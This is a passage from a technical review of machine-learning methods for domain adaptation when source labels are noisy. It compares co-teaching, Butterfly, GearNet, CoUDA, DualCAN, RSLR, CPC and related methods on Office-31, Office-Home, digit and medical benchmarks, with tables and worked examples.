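The first network now trains on the mislabelled mug again only if the second network also has a low loss on it. How much this helps depends on how similar the two networks' errors are. If each network accepts 10% of the wrong labels, then out of every 100 wrong labels the first accepts, the second also accepts 10 when their errors are independent, 55 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and all 100 when the errors are identical. *Co-teaching* leaves theoretical guarantees to future work.

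On Office-31, co-teaching alone does not reliably beat ordinary training. At 40% uniform label noise, Xie and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 37.3% for co-teaching, while their six results for a plain ResNet-50 average 39.0%. Co-teaching gains 3.2 points with Amazon as the source and 0.1 with Webcam, but loses 8.5 with DSLR, the smallest domain. Filters that use one network also help least on small sources, so adding a second network doesn't seem to solve this problem.

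### Butterfly: four networks and two kinds of labels

Co-teaching was designed for a single domain. *Butterfly* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2019) extends it to domain adaptation, where wrong labels come from both the corrupted source and the pseudo-labels on the target. One pair of networks trains on a mixture of source images and pseudo-labelled target images, and a second pair trains only on pseudo-labelled target images. For images of digits, all four networks share the convolutional layers that extract features.

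Training works as follows:

1. In the first epoch there are no pseudo-labels yet, so both pairs train on the noisy source.
2. In every batch, the two networks of a pair exchange their low-loss examples as in co-teaching. The two pairs do not exchange examples with each other.
3. After each epoch, the first pair labels a random selection of target images. It keeps a label only if both networks agree and at least one is confident, with a threshold of 95% on the digit tasks.
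4. These images join the training data of both pairs, and the number of images selected for labelling grows as training continues.
5. At the end, the second pair classifies the target.

In the digit experiments, the first pair keeps 92% of the mixture in the first epoch and 60% from the fifth epoch on. The second pair ends up keeping 95% of its pseudo-labelled images. A penalty pushes the first pair's weights apart so that the two networks learn from different features.

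Liu and colleagues check labels in both domains because their upper bound on target error has separate terms for wrong source labels and wrong pseudo-labels. Both terms approach zero as the share of wrong labels among the selected examples approaches zero. The theorem doesn't show that Butterfly's selection brings that share close to zero.

### Results on digits

The experiments adapt models between MNIST and SYN Digits, a set of synthetic digit images. Corrupted source labels change either to any other digit with equal probability or to the next class. When 45% of labels are changed to the next class, a narrow majority of 55% stay correct.

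The baselines include asymmetric tri-training (ATDA), in which two networks assign pseudo-labels and a third trains on them. Two other baselines relabel the source data using co-teaching, then adapt with TCL or ATDA. The values are target accuracies in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Task and source noise | DAN | DANN | ATDA | TCL | Co-teaching, then TCL | Co-teaching, then ATDA | Butterfly |
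|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYN to MNIST, 20% uniform | 90.7 | 75.2 | 89.9 | 80.2 | 85.9 | 95.2 | 95.9 |
| SYN to MNIST, 45% uniform | 89.3 | 65.9 | 87.5 | 68.5 | 75.7 | 92.0 | 95.0 |
| SYN to MNIST, 20% next class | 90.2 | 79.1 | 56.0 | 80.8 | 88.6 | 95.4 | 95.3 |
| SYN to MNIST, 45% next class | 67.0 | 55.3 | 53.7 | 56.0 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 90.2 |
| MNIST to SYN, 20% uniform | 30.6 | 53.5 | 49.8 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
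| MNIST to SYN, 45% uniform | 28.2 | 43.8 | 17.2 | 49.9 | 51.2 | 54.3 | 56.2 |
| MNIST to SYN, 20% next class | 40.8 | 58.8 | 33.7 | 58.9 | 59.1 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| MNIST to SYN, 45% next class | 28.4 | 43.7 | 19.5 | 45.3 | 47.2 | 46.8 | 56.6 |
| Average | 58.2 | 58.0 | 50.9 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 71.7 | 75.8 |

Butterfly leads the best two-step method by 4.1 points on average. Three quarters of that lead comes from the two tasks where 45% of labels are flipped to the next class, which Butterfly leads by 14.8 and 9.8 points. On the other six tasks, its lead averages 1.4 points. Both methods use co-teaching, so the gap reflects their other differences, such as Butterfly also checking the pseudo-labels, and not the value of exchanging examples.

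RSLR is more accurate than Butterfly on these tasks, averaging 93.1% in Li and colleagues' results. It has two labelling heads and repairs wrong labels.

Liu and colleagues set the final share of labels kept at 60% for all the digit tasks, whatever the noise rate, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. With SYN Digits as the source, the mixture contains about 494,000 source images and at most 10,000 target images. At 45% noise, at least 7% of the labels that the first pair keeps must therefore be wrong. The paper plots the share of wrong labels falling towards zero only for the case where 20% of labels are flipped to the next class, which leaves enough correct labels to fill the 60% share.

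### What the exchange itself adds

Liu and colleagues also tested variants of Butterfly on the digits, on 24 tasks of classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, and on three tasks with Bing photographs as the source.

| Variant | Digits | Reviews | Bing photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly | 75.8 | 63.8 | 62.4 |
| MentorNet's selection instead of the exchange | 70.9 | 63.4 | 62.3 |
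| No penalty to keep the first pair different | 74.5 | 63.6 | 62.3 |
| Training where the networks disagree | 59.2 | 61.4 | 59.8 |
| Six networks | 59.8 | 61.3 | 61.5 |

The second row is the closest available test of whether two networks should check each other. Using MentorNet's selection, which has no exchange between networks, lowers accuracy by 5.0 points on the digits but by only 0.4 on the reviews and 0.1 on the photographs. The digit average combines all four kinds of noise, so it does not show whether the exchange helps more with uniform flips or with flips to one class.

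Using more networks to check the data does not guarantee better training data. The fourth row uses an older two-network rule called Decoupling and does much worse than MentorNet's selection. The six-network version adds a third pair that checks source data alone, and it loses 16 points on the digits.

Co-teaching can also lower accuracy when used as a separate first step. On the reviews with 20% label noise, it reduces TCL's accuracy from 67.4% to 64.7% and ATDA's from 69.4% to 66.4%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to co-teaching's difficulty in identifying the clean reviews.

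### GearNet: from source to target and back

The two models in GearNet learn from different domains. Model A trains on the noisy source labels, and model B on pseudo-labels for the target:

1. Train A on the source and use it to label the target images.
2. In the backward step, train a new model B on those pseudo-labels. An extra loss keeps B's predictions on source images close to A's.
3. In the forward step, restart A and train it on the source labels. The same kind of loss keeps its predictions on target images close to B's.
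4. Use A to update the pseudo-labels, and repeat steps 2 and 3.

Xie and colleagues restart each model before training it so that it does not carry over wrong labels it has memorised. The loss that ties the models together is a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + Σ qᵢ × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two models give to class i. If one model gives "mug" 90% and "stapler" 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.54. GearNet multiplies the divergence by 0.1 before adding it to the training loss, so the models have only a small influence on each other.

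GearNet can be built on other methods. The next table shows how many points it adds to each. These gains are recalculated from the individual task results because three of the printed averages are wrong.

| Source noise | Co-teaching | DANN | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31, 20% uniform | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Office-31, 40% uniform | 2.2 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Office-31, 20% directed | 3.0 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
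| Office-31, 40% directed | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Office-Home, 20% uniform | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

These gains are too consistent to be chance. With five runs per task and a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two six-task averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. However, one of the paper's figures plots the best accuracy across all steps. If the tables also report the best step, some of the gain comes from using target labels to choose among several models.

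The gains on Office-31 shrink as the noise increases. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the tasks with Amazon as the target, where a model trained on a small, noisy source has to label a much larger domain. Many of the pseudo-labels are then wrong, and model B passes the errors back. From DSLR to Amazon at 40% uniform noise, adding GearNet to TCL lowers accuracy from 30.4% to 28.9%.

Removing the divergence loss lowers accuracy by 0.02 to 5.1 points in all twelve comparisons the paper reports. The largest drop is for DANN on the DSLR to Webcam task at 40% noise, where accuracy falls from 54.2% to 49.1%, slightly below DANN without GearNet.

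In Li and colleagues' table for Office-31 at 40% label noise, the printed average accuracy is 76.7% for GearNet and 83.6% for RDA. That is a gap of 6.9 points, but the gap calculated from the individual task results is 8.3. RDA also leads on Office-Home, by 8.9 points at 20% noise, 2.8 at 40% and 1.3 at 60%. GearNet beats undefended DAN there by only 0.5 to 3.1 points.

The two defences can also be combined. Xie and colleagues added GearNet to RDA on the Webcam-to-DSLR task with 20% noise and reported an improvement, but they showed it only as a plotted curve.

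### CoUDA: using disagreement without discarding images

Medical datasets often have several rare classes, and a loss filter can remove too many images from them. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Medical Image Diagnosis*, therefore keep every image. Their method, CoUDA, trains two networks that share a domain discriminator and a layer that models labelling errors.

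The shared noise layer adjusts the classifier's predictions for expected label errors, as DCIC does with its noise matrix. Its estimated error rates depend on the image's features as well as its class, because misleading images are more likely to get wrong labels. The predicted probability of the given label m is:

P(label m) = Σₖ P(label m | true class k, features) × P(true class k)

Suppose a network gives an image a 95% probability of being a mug and a 5% probability of being a stapler. If the layer estimates that such mugs get the label "stapler" 40% of the time and staplers get it 60% of the time, the probability of that label is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 41%. The cross-entropy loss for the label falls from 3.0 to 0.9, so training pushes the network much less towards memorising it.

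When aligning the domains, CoUDA gives more weight to images on which its two networks disagree, on the assumption that these are harder to align. Each image's weight is 2 minus the cosine similarity of the two predictions, so it is 1 when they match and 2 when they do not overlap at all. A further loss keeps the predictions different, because two identical networks would give every image the same weight. The final prediction is the average of the two networks' predictions.

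Zhang and colleagues first tested CoUDA on colon tissue. The source contains 44,542 image patches from slide scans with coarse, partly wrong annotations, and the target contains microscope images. With three classes, CoUDA reaches 87.8%, compared with 81.3% for TCL and 82.5% for CLAN, an adaptation method with no defence against label noise. With four classes, CoUDA reaches 78.4%, compared with 69.2% for TCL and 73.0% for CLAN.

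Part of this advantage exists before adaptation. When trained only on source data, CoUDA's two networks together score 72.5% and 53.1% on the two tasks, 3.6 and 2.8 points more than a single network with its own noise layer. The shared noise layer may not be the only reason, because CoUDA also averages the two networks' predictions and uses a loss that gives more weight to difficult examples.

They also tested CoUDA on adapting from pneumonia to COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 98.1% at 10% label noise, 97.3% at 20% and 95.7% at 40%. A model that called every image healthy would be 95.4% accurate, because 885 of the 928 test images are healthy. The published accuracies and recalls are enough to calculate how many cases each method found.

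| Label noise | CLAN: cases found | False alarms | TCL: cases found | False alarms | CoUDA: cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 of 43 | 17 | 25 of 43 | 8 | 28 of 43 | 3 |
| 20% | 24 of 43 | 91 | 16 of 43 | 7 | 28 of 43 | 10 |
| 40% | 8 of 43 | 98 | 17 of 43 | 76 | 16 of 43 | 13 |

At 20% noise, CoUDA still finds as many cases as it does at 10%. At 40%, it misses 27 of the 43 cases, one more than TCL, so its 6.7-point lead in accuracy comes entirely from fewer false alarms.

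Zhang and colleagues tested CoUDA on Office-31 with a smaller network, at most 20 labelled source images per class, and classes of deliberately unequal size, so their results are not comparable with the standard ones. With 10% label noise, CoUDA averages 65.3%, DANN 61.4% and TCL 60.0%. When the noise doubles to 20%, CoUDA's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class, falls from 63.0% to 53.5%, and TCL's falls from 56.7% to 41.5%.

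### CSR: two adaptation models

Zuo and colleagues introduced CSR in 2021 as a module that can be added to an existing adaptation method. According to Zhi and colleagues, CSR trains two symmetrical adaptation models and uses both the examples on which the models agree and those on which they disagree. The table below shows Zhi and colleagues' results with CAN, the clustering method, as the base. It includes their own method, CPC, which can be built on CAN without a second adaptation model.

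| | CAN | CAN with CSR | CAN with CPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31, 40% label noise | 84.3 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| Office-Home, 40% label noise | 44.9 | 59.3 | 64.7 |
| Bing-Caltech, real errors | 78.0 | 84.4 | 85.5 |

CSR's gain of 14.4 points on Office-Home probably overstates how well it resists label noise. The gain averages 23.1 points on the three tasks with Art as the target, where CAN trails MDD by the most, compared with 15.6 points for Clipart and about 9.5 for Product or Real-World. Part of the gain may therefore come from correcting poor clusters that CAN would produce even with clean labels. With CSR, CAN is 5.8 points ahead of MDD.

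### The cost of additional networks

Only Zhang and colleagues report both accuracy and the computing resources used. They trained CoUDA with two to five networks on the three-class colon task.

| Networks | Accuracy | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.8 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 16,783 |
| 3 | 90.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 23,421 |
| 4 | 92.1 | 12.2 | 6.3 | 30,058 |
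| 5 | 93.3 | 14.4 | 7.8 | 36,697 |

Each additional network adds less accuracy than the one before (2.5, 1.8 and 1.2 points) but requires about the same extra computation. Some of the gain may come from averaging more predictions, which often raises accuracy even when the networks train separately. The paper does not test this, which would require averaging the predictions of separately trained networks, each with its own noise layer.

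GearNet's main drawback is its training time. It takes ten steps after the initial training, and each step starts with a new model. If every step lasts the full 200 epochs, GearNet needs eleven training runs where the base method needs one. It gains two to five points, but a fair comparison would give the base method the same amount of training, for instance by averaging eleven separate runs. After training, though, GearNet can classify images with model A alone, while CoUDA has to run both networks.

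### Do the two models make independent errors?

Two networks trained on the same corrupted source can memorise the same wrong labels. In co-teaching and Butterfly, both networks also process the same batches, and Butterfly's networks share their feature layers on the digit tasks. The networks differ mainly in their random starting weights. With a pretrained ResNet-50, most of the starting weights are identical too, because only the new layers start at random.

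The networks can probably differ most under uniform flips, because they may memorise the details of a particular photograph at different times. But if 40% of all staplers are labelled "tape dispenser", both networks are likely to learn that consistent pattern together. Their agreement is then weak evidence that a label is correct.

GearNet trains its two models on different labels, but model B's labels come from model A. At 40% uniform noise, most of B's labels may be wrong. B can correct some of these errors by grouping similar target images, but if A mislabels a whole group, B will tend to repeat the mistake.

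The theory does not show an advantage for two networks either. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on CoUDA's target error, but the bound is the same for the pair as for one of its networks. They also assume that the true noise matrix is known.

The overlap would be easy to measure in experiments with injected noise, because the experimenter knows which labels are wrong. One could record which wrong labels each network accepts in every epoch and compare the overlap with what independent errors would produce. One could also train each network on a different half of the source, so that neither trains on the other's wrong labels. This would make their errors more independent, but in DSLR it would leave each network only eight images per class, about five of them correctly labelled at 40% noise.

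## Can wrong labels be repaired instead of discarded?

Relabeling suspect source images gives higher target accuracy than discarding them, by about two to five points on Office-31 at 40% label noise. The advantage probably grows at higher noise levels, although most of the evidence for this comes from one paper. Relabeling works poorly when classes look alike, because the model that proposes the new labels was itself trained on the wrong ones.

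### What a filter has left at high noise

A perfect filter keeps all the correctly labelled images and no others. At 80% label noise, that leaves a fifth of the source images, or about three per class in the DSLR domain of Office-31. Repairing the labels instead can keep every image in training, but some of the new labels will be wrong.

The bound that Ghosh and colleagues proved for symmetric losses gives a rough idea of how many errors repair can afford. If errors are spread evenly over K classes, n images with an error rate of e are worth about as much as this number of correctly labelled images:

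n × (1 − eK/(K − 1))²

A perfect filter leaves n × (1 − noise rate) images. Setting this equal to the corresponding number for repair gives the error rate at which the two methods break even, shown here for the 31 classes of Office-31.

| Label noise | Correct images per class, Amazon | Correct images per class, DSLR | Break-even error rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55 | 10 | 22% |
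| 50% | 45 | 8 | 28% |
| 60% | 36 | 6 | 36% |
| 70% | 27 | 5 | 44% |
| 80% | 18 | 3 | 53% |

To beat a perfect filter, the repaired labels have to be at least 78% correct at 40% noise, but only 47% correct at 80% noise. However, the errors that remain after repair are rarely spread evenly, which makes them more harmful than this calculation assumes.

### DualCAN: repairing labels and images

DualCAN, the method of Wang and colleagues, repairs both domains. Its network has one feature extractor and two classifiers, one for the source and one for the target. After initial training on the noisy source, it repeats four steps:

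1. The source classifier assigns pseudo-labels to the target images.
2. A repair module corrects the pseudo-labels, and the target classifier trains on them. This classifier also learns to give the same prediction for a lightly and a heavily altered copy of each target image.
3. The repair module corrects the source images and their labels.
4. The source classifier and the feature extractor train on the repaired source. The target classifier stays fixed, and the features change until it also classifies the repaired source images correctly.

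The last step transfers information from the target back to the source. CST has a similar reverse step, but it checks the pseudo-labels against the source labels as given, while DualCAN repairs the source labels first.

The repair module starts from the 8% of images with the lowest loss, which it trusts. It averages their features to get one centre per class, and measures the distance from each centre to its furthest trusted image. This distance is the radius of the class. The module then finds the nearest centre for every other source image and applies these rules:

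- If the image lies outside the radius, the module treats it as feature noise and moves its features towards the centre.
- If the image lies inside the radius but has a different label, the module treats it as label noise and gives it the class of the centre.
- If the image lies inside the radius and has the same label, it stays as it is.

The first rule uses this formula:

new features = (1 − η) × old features + η × centre

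The weight η falls to zero during training, so the network eventually trains on the degraded images without this help.

For example, suppose features have two dimensions, the mug centre is at (2, 1) with a radius of 1.5, and the stapler centre is at (8, 1). A photograph at (3, 1) with the label "stapler" is 1 unit from the mug centre, so its label changes to "mug". A blurred photograph at (4, 3) with the label "mug" is 2.8 units from the mug centre and 4.5 from the stapler centre. It lies outside the mug radius, so with η = 0.5 its features move to (3, 2), which is 1.4 units from the mug centre and inside the radius.

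If the blurred mug had the label "stapler", the rules would move its features towards the mugs but leave the wrong label in place. A later round could correct the label if the image then fell inside the radius. This gap matters little at 40% mixed corruption, where only 4% of images have both faults.

Small source datasets are a bigger difficulty. In DSLR, 8% of the images is 40 photographs for 31 classes. A class with one trusted image starts with a radius of zero, so the module cannot relabel any image to that class, and a class with no trusted images has no centre. Wang and colleagues say they use 8% in most tasks but do not list the exceptions, which may include those with DSLR as the source.

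### How much DualCAN gains from repair

On Office-31 at 40% corruption, DualCAN's published average accuracy is 88.1% with wrong labels, 89.4% with degraded images and 88.8% with both. It scores 89.8% with uncorrupted source data, so 40% wrong labels lower its accuracy by only 1.7 points.

Under label corruption, DualCAN leads RDA by about 3 points when the source is Amazon or Webcam and by 6.4 points when it is DSLR. This fits the idea that repair matters most when few correct labels remain. But from DSLR to Amazon, where DualCAN leads RDA by 9.8 points, it also beats MDD, the method that RDA extends, by 3.6 points when the source is clean, so part of the lead has a cause other than repair.

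Wang and colleagues also switched off parts of the repair module at 40% mixed corruption:

| Version of DualCAN | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 88.8 |
| Without image repair | 88.2 |
| Without repair of target pseudo-labels | 85.0 |
| Without label repair | 80.5 |
| Without any source repair | 79.4 |

Without label repair, DualCAN is no better than undefended MDD, which scores 81.0%. This test compares repairing wrong labels with training on them, but in practice the alternative is to delete them. RDA deletes them and scores 86.4%, so the benefit of repair over deletion may be closer to two points than to eight. On Office-Home at 160% mixed corruption, DualCAN's lead over RDA grows to about 15 points.

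### RSLR: relabelling only when predictions agree

RSLR, the defence by Li and colleagues, relabels fewer images than DualCAN. It has a shared feature extractor with three small classifiers, or heads, on top. Two labelling heads repair the source and assign pseudo-labels to the target, and a target head makes the final predictions. Training works as follows:

1. Train the labelling heads on the noisy source, and stop before they memorise many wrong labels.
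2. Fit two overlapping bell-shaped distributions to each head's losses. Treat a source image as clean if it belongs to the low-loss group with a probability above 60%, and otherwise as suspect.
3. Have both heads predict a label for a lightly altered copy and a heavily altered copy of each suspect source image and each target image. If the predictions agree, the image gets that label. If they differ, it stays out of training for now.
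4. Select equally many newly labelled images from every class.
5. Train the labelling heads on the clean and the selected images, and the target head on the selected target images only. Then repeat from step 2.

The fourth step, class rebalancing, prevents the classes that the model predicts most often from dominating training. The share of relabeled images selected starts at 40% on the Office datasets and rises by five percentage points per epoch to a maximum of 80%. With 310 relabeled images and 31 classes, a 40% share allows four images per class.

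Li and colleagues compared the agreement rule with the more common practice of accepting any confident prediction. On the Amazon-to-Webcam and Amazon-to-DSLR tasks, pseudo-labels chosen by agreement stayed accurate throughout training, while those chosen by confidence became less accurate.

Li and colleagues also ran RSLR without relabelled source images, which is the most direct published comparison between repairing images and discarding them. Removing the method's three main components one at a time at 40% label noise lowers accuracy on Office-31 by 1.3, 3.7 and 5.8 points. They name rebalancing and the reuse of noisy images as more important than the third component, the second labelling head, so repair appears to add about four to six points.

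### From 40% to 80% wrong labels

The results for defended methods on Office-31 above 40% label noise come mainly from Li and colleagues. The last column leaves out the two tasks with DSLR as the source domain.

| Label noise | RDA | RSLR | RSLR's lead | Lead with Amazon or Webcam as source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 83.6 | 85.6 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 68.0 | 79.2 | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| 60% | 60.3 | 71.6 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
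| 70% | 48.4 | 61.8 | 13.4 | 11.1 |
| 80% | 24.0 | 50.0 | 26.0 | 20.2 |

RDA's 24.0% at 80% noise includes the two suspicious results of 0.1% with DSLR as the source. A failed run or a misprint is a more likely cause than the shortage of clean images that Li and colleagues cite, because even guessing would get about 3% right. Clean images would still be scarce, since RDA's rule would keep only about 80 DSLR photographs, fewer than three per class.

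RDA's results also drop abruptly between 40% and 50% noise. Its average falls by 15.6 points, compared with 7.7 between 50% and 60%. From Amazon to Webcam, it scores 89.7% at 40% noise, 61.4% at 50% and 58.6% at 60%. A change of set-up probably explains the abrupt drop, because the 40% results are from Han and colleagues' paper, while the others appear to be new runs by Li and colleagues. RDA's filter does not explain it, since the share of images it keeps falls gradually over this range, from 52% to 40% to 32%. Some of RSLR's lead above 40% noise may therefore come from how Li and colleagues ran RDA.

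Office-Home allows a cleaner comparison because both methods' results at 20% and 60% noise appear to come from the same experiments. RSLR's lead over RDA grows from 2.6 points at 20% noise (68.4% against 65.8%) to 11.0 points at 60% (57.1% against 46.1%). RDA is ahead on the three tasks with Art as the target at 20% noise, but RSLR leads on all twelve tasks at 60%. The two methods adapt to the target in different ways, so label repair may not account for all of the increase.

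### A method that neither filters nor repairs

A method can score highly at 60% or 80% noise without repairing labels. Ryu, Bae and Lim (2020), in *Collaborative Training of Balanced Random Forests for Open Set Domain Adaptation*, train on all the noisy labels but use a classifier that is hard to overfit. Their method, CoBRF, combines 100 decision trees, each of which repeatedly tests the images' features to sort them into smaller and smaller groups.

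Each test splits the source images in a group into two equal halves. The tree tries 15 possible splits and chooses the one with the highest value of:

(1 − λ) × class information gain − λ × domain information gain

The first gain is high when a split separates the source classes, and the second is high when the split separates source images from target images. Subtracting the second from the first therefore favours splits that treat both domains alike. A tree makes at most eight splits in a row, enough to divide the 2,817 Amazon images into 256 groups of about 11. One wrong label has little influence on a group of that size, and combining the trees reduces that influence further.

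| | RDA | CoBRF | RSLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31, 60% noise | 60.3 | 65.6 | 71.6 |
| Office-31, 80% noise | 24.0 | 44.3 | 50.0 |
| Office-Home, 60% noise | 46.1 | 56.8 | 57.1 |

The figures come from two papers with different set-ups, so small differences mean little. Still, CoBRF closes about half of the gap between RDA and RSLR on Office-31 at 60% noise, and nearly all of the gap on Office-Home. A classifier that resists memorisation might therefore achieve much of RSLR's gain over RDA.

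### Correcting the two most confused classes

Confusing Pair Correction (CPC), by Zhi and colleagues, repairs the pseudo-labels on the target instead of the source labels. The first part of the method gives every target image a pseudo-label:

1. Average the features of the source images with each label to get one prototype per class.
2. Give each target image the class of the most similar prototype.
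3. For each class, average the 80% of its target images that are closest to the prototype. The new prototype is the midpoint between this average and the old prototype.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then train the network on the target images with their pseudo-labels.

Each update halves the influence of the source labels, so after three updates the source averages contribute an eighth of each prototype. This may be why this part's accuracy on Office-31 is about the same at 60% label noise as without noise.

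Similar classes remain a problem, because their prototypes are close together and one class can absorb the other. The second part of CPC looks for the pair of classes where this is most likely. It considers only classes with high average losses and records the model's first and second choice for each target image. For each ordered pair of classes, it then calculates:

f(α, β) = images with first choice α and second choice β / all images with first choice α

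Suppose "hole punch" is the first choice for 50 images and "stapler" is the second choice for 30 of them, so f is 0.6. In the other direction, suppose "stapler" is the first choice for 40 images and "hole punch" is the second choice for 12 of them, so f is 0.3. CPC picks the pair with the highest f and changes the pseudo-labels of the high-loss images in the first class, here from "hole punch" to "stapler". It then recalculates the prototypes and trains again.

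On Office-31 at 40% label noise, pair correction raises average accuracy from 83.6% to 86.3%. When CPC is built on CAN, a clustering method, the average rises further to 87.4%, and accuracy on Office-Home is 64.7%.

CPC's results on Office-Home depend strongly on the target. On the three tasks with Clipart as the target, the CAN version averages 44.8%, which is 9.5 points below RSLR in Li and colleagues' results. On the other nine tasks, it averages 4.4 points more than RSLR. Each class's prototype is a single average, which may describe clip art badly because drawings of the same object can look very different. RSLR does not assume that each class forms one compact group.

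### When relabelling breaks as many labels as it fixes

Zhi and colleagues separately tested relabelling source images by the nearest prototype. This worked well in DSLR, where only 3.6% of labels stayed wrong, but hardly helped in Clipart, where the share of wrong labels fell by 0.1 percentage points.

This relabelling replaces every label, so the error rate afterwards is the prototype classifier's own error rate, which is about 40% in Clipart. If the classifier is equally accurate on correctly and wrongly labelled images, it corrects 60% of the roughly 1,750 wrong labels, or about 1,050, and makes wrong 40% of the roughly 2,630 correct ones, also about 1,050.

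Relabelling every image helps only if the classifier's error rate is lower than the share of source labels that are already wrong. A classifier with a 40% error rate would double the number of wrong labels in a source with 20% noise, leave it unchanged in one with 40% noise and halve it in one with 80% noise. In practice, the classifier's error rate also rises with the noise. DualCAN and RSLR reduce the risk of replacing correct labels with wrong ones by relabelling only images that pass a test.

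### UMRDA and the ranking at 40% noise

Zhuo, Wang and Huang introduced UMRDA in 2022, and two of them later worked on CPC. According to Zhi and colleagues, UMRDA takes more computation than CPC because its uncertainty rank component trains on two batches of examples and produces two models. UMRDA scores 87.1% on Office-31 at 40% label noise, 0.3 points below the CAN version of CPC, a difference too small to rank the two methods.

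| Method | Treatment of suspect labels | Office-31, 40% label noise |
|---|---|---|
| RDA | Discards source images | 83.6 |
| NTDA | Discards source images | 83.8 |
| CAN | None | 84.3 |
| RSLR | Repairs source labels and selects pseudo-labels | 85.6 |
| CPC | Repairs target pseudo-labels | 86.3 |
| UMRDA | Models uncertainty | 87.1 |
| CPC built on CAN | Repairs target pseudo-labels | 87.4 |
| DualCAN | Repairs source labels and target pseudo-labels | 88.1 |

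All the repair methods in the table score higher than the two filters, but so does CAN, which has no defence against label noise. At this noise level, how well a method uses the target images may matter as much as how it handles wrong source labels.

### How repair can entrench errors

Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) prove in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* that retraining a linear classifier on its own predictions can raise its accuracy when there are two classes and the labels were randomly flipped. The benefit grows with the noise rate and with the distance between the classes. In a simulated example, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the classes were far apart, but did not improve it when they were close together.

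The first classifier in the proof averages over many noisy labels, so it usually classifies examples far from the boundary correctly even if their given labels are wrong. Its errors concentrate near the boundary. Repairing labels can therefore turn errors scattered over all classes into errors between similar classes. Extra data cannot correct these errors once the wrong labels outnumber the right ones.

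The proof has narrow conditions. The flip rate p must be close to 50%, and the number of examples n must fall within this range, where d is the number of features and ≲ ignores constant factors:

d/(1 − 2p)² × log(d/(1 − 2p)²) ≲ n ≲ d²/(1 − 2p)²

It therefore explains why repair can help but does not predict how much it will help on a collection like Office-31.

Das and colleagues also tried filtering, by retraining only on examples whose predicted label matches the given one. In their experiments, this worked better than retraining on all the predictions. On CIFAR-100 with labels randomised for privacy, it raised accuracy by 6.4 points. With plain random flipping, their privacy setting would leave only 17% of the labels correct, but that is still about 84 correctly labelled images per class, compared with three in DSLR at 80% noise. Whether to repair or discard labels may therefore depend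 more on the number of correctly labelled images left than on the noise rate.

Wrong repairs can also persist during training. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tracked the labels that DivideMix, an earlier method, assigned to CIFAR-10 images at 90% label noise. DivideMix removes suspect labels and replaces them with predictions. It rarely repeated the given wrong label, but a large share of its replacements were wrong throughout training. Chen and colleagues therefore blend the two:

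new label = w × given label + (1 − w) × prediction

Here w is the estimated probability that the given label is correct. For example, if the given label is "stapler" with w = 0.3, and the model predicts 80% "mug" and 20% "stapler", the new label is 56% "mug" and 44% "stapler". Two networks estimate w for each other, and wrong replacements become much rarer.

Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, object that this formula trusts the prediction more whenever it trusts the given label less, although both can be wrong. They tested this on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 in which people mislabelled about 40% of the images. Among images whose labels the method rated as probably clean, the prediction matched the given label 99.7% of the time but was correct for only 74.7%. Their remedy scores the two separately and gives the prediction this weight:

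(1 − trust in the given label) × trust in the prediction

With trust scores of 0.2 for the label and 0.3 for the prediction, the prediction gets a weight of 0.24 instead of 0.8. The two weights add up to only 0.44, so the image also counts for less in training. Adding this weighting to Chen and colleagues' method raises accuracy by an average of 1.2 points with artificial noise and 0.5 with human errors. The trust score for the prediction is only the model's confidence, so a confident mistake can still get a large weight.

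Fan and Li also found a problem for methods that measure distances to class centres, such as DualCAN and CPC. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise and found that the share of mislabelled images closer to the centre of their wrong class than to that of their true class rose from 29.0% in the first block of layers to 99.7% in the last. Once a network has memorised a mug as a stapler, the mug's features lie among those of staplers, so its label looks correct. Repair based on the final features therefore has to begin before memorisation has gone far.

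Repair with CPC can be unstable when two classes are similar. In one run from Amazon to DSLR, the first correction changed hole punches to staplers, which gave 100% accuracy for staplers but only 48% for hole punches. The second changed staplers to hole punches and reversed the imbalance. After a third, accuracy was about 90% for both classes. A user without target labels could not tell which stage was best. Zhi and colleagues add that the method may struggle with three or more similar classes, and that choosing the wrong pair can make the model worse.

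Comparing an image with its neighbours instead of a class centre might help when images within a class vary widely, as in Clipart. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Adaptive Hashing via Structural Noise Modeling and Correction*, correct noisy examples with a weighted vote of nearby high-confidence examples, though for image retrieval rather than classification. The vote can still be wrong if a whole group of neighbours has the same wrong label.

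Labels are harder to repair when they flip towards a single class than when they flip uniformly, and Li and colleagues tested single-class flips only on digits. When 45% of labels changed to the next digit, RSLR scored 97.7% from SYN Digits to MNIST, close to the 98.5% it reached with uniform flips. From MNIST to SYN Digits, it scored 80.3%, compared with 88.7% with uniform flips. The digit sources have thousands of correctly labelled examples per class, so these results are weak evidence of how RSLR would handle staplers and tape dispensers in a domain with 16 photographs of each.

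## Do the results hold for real errors, deliberate errors and unseen target domains?

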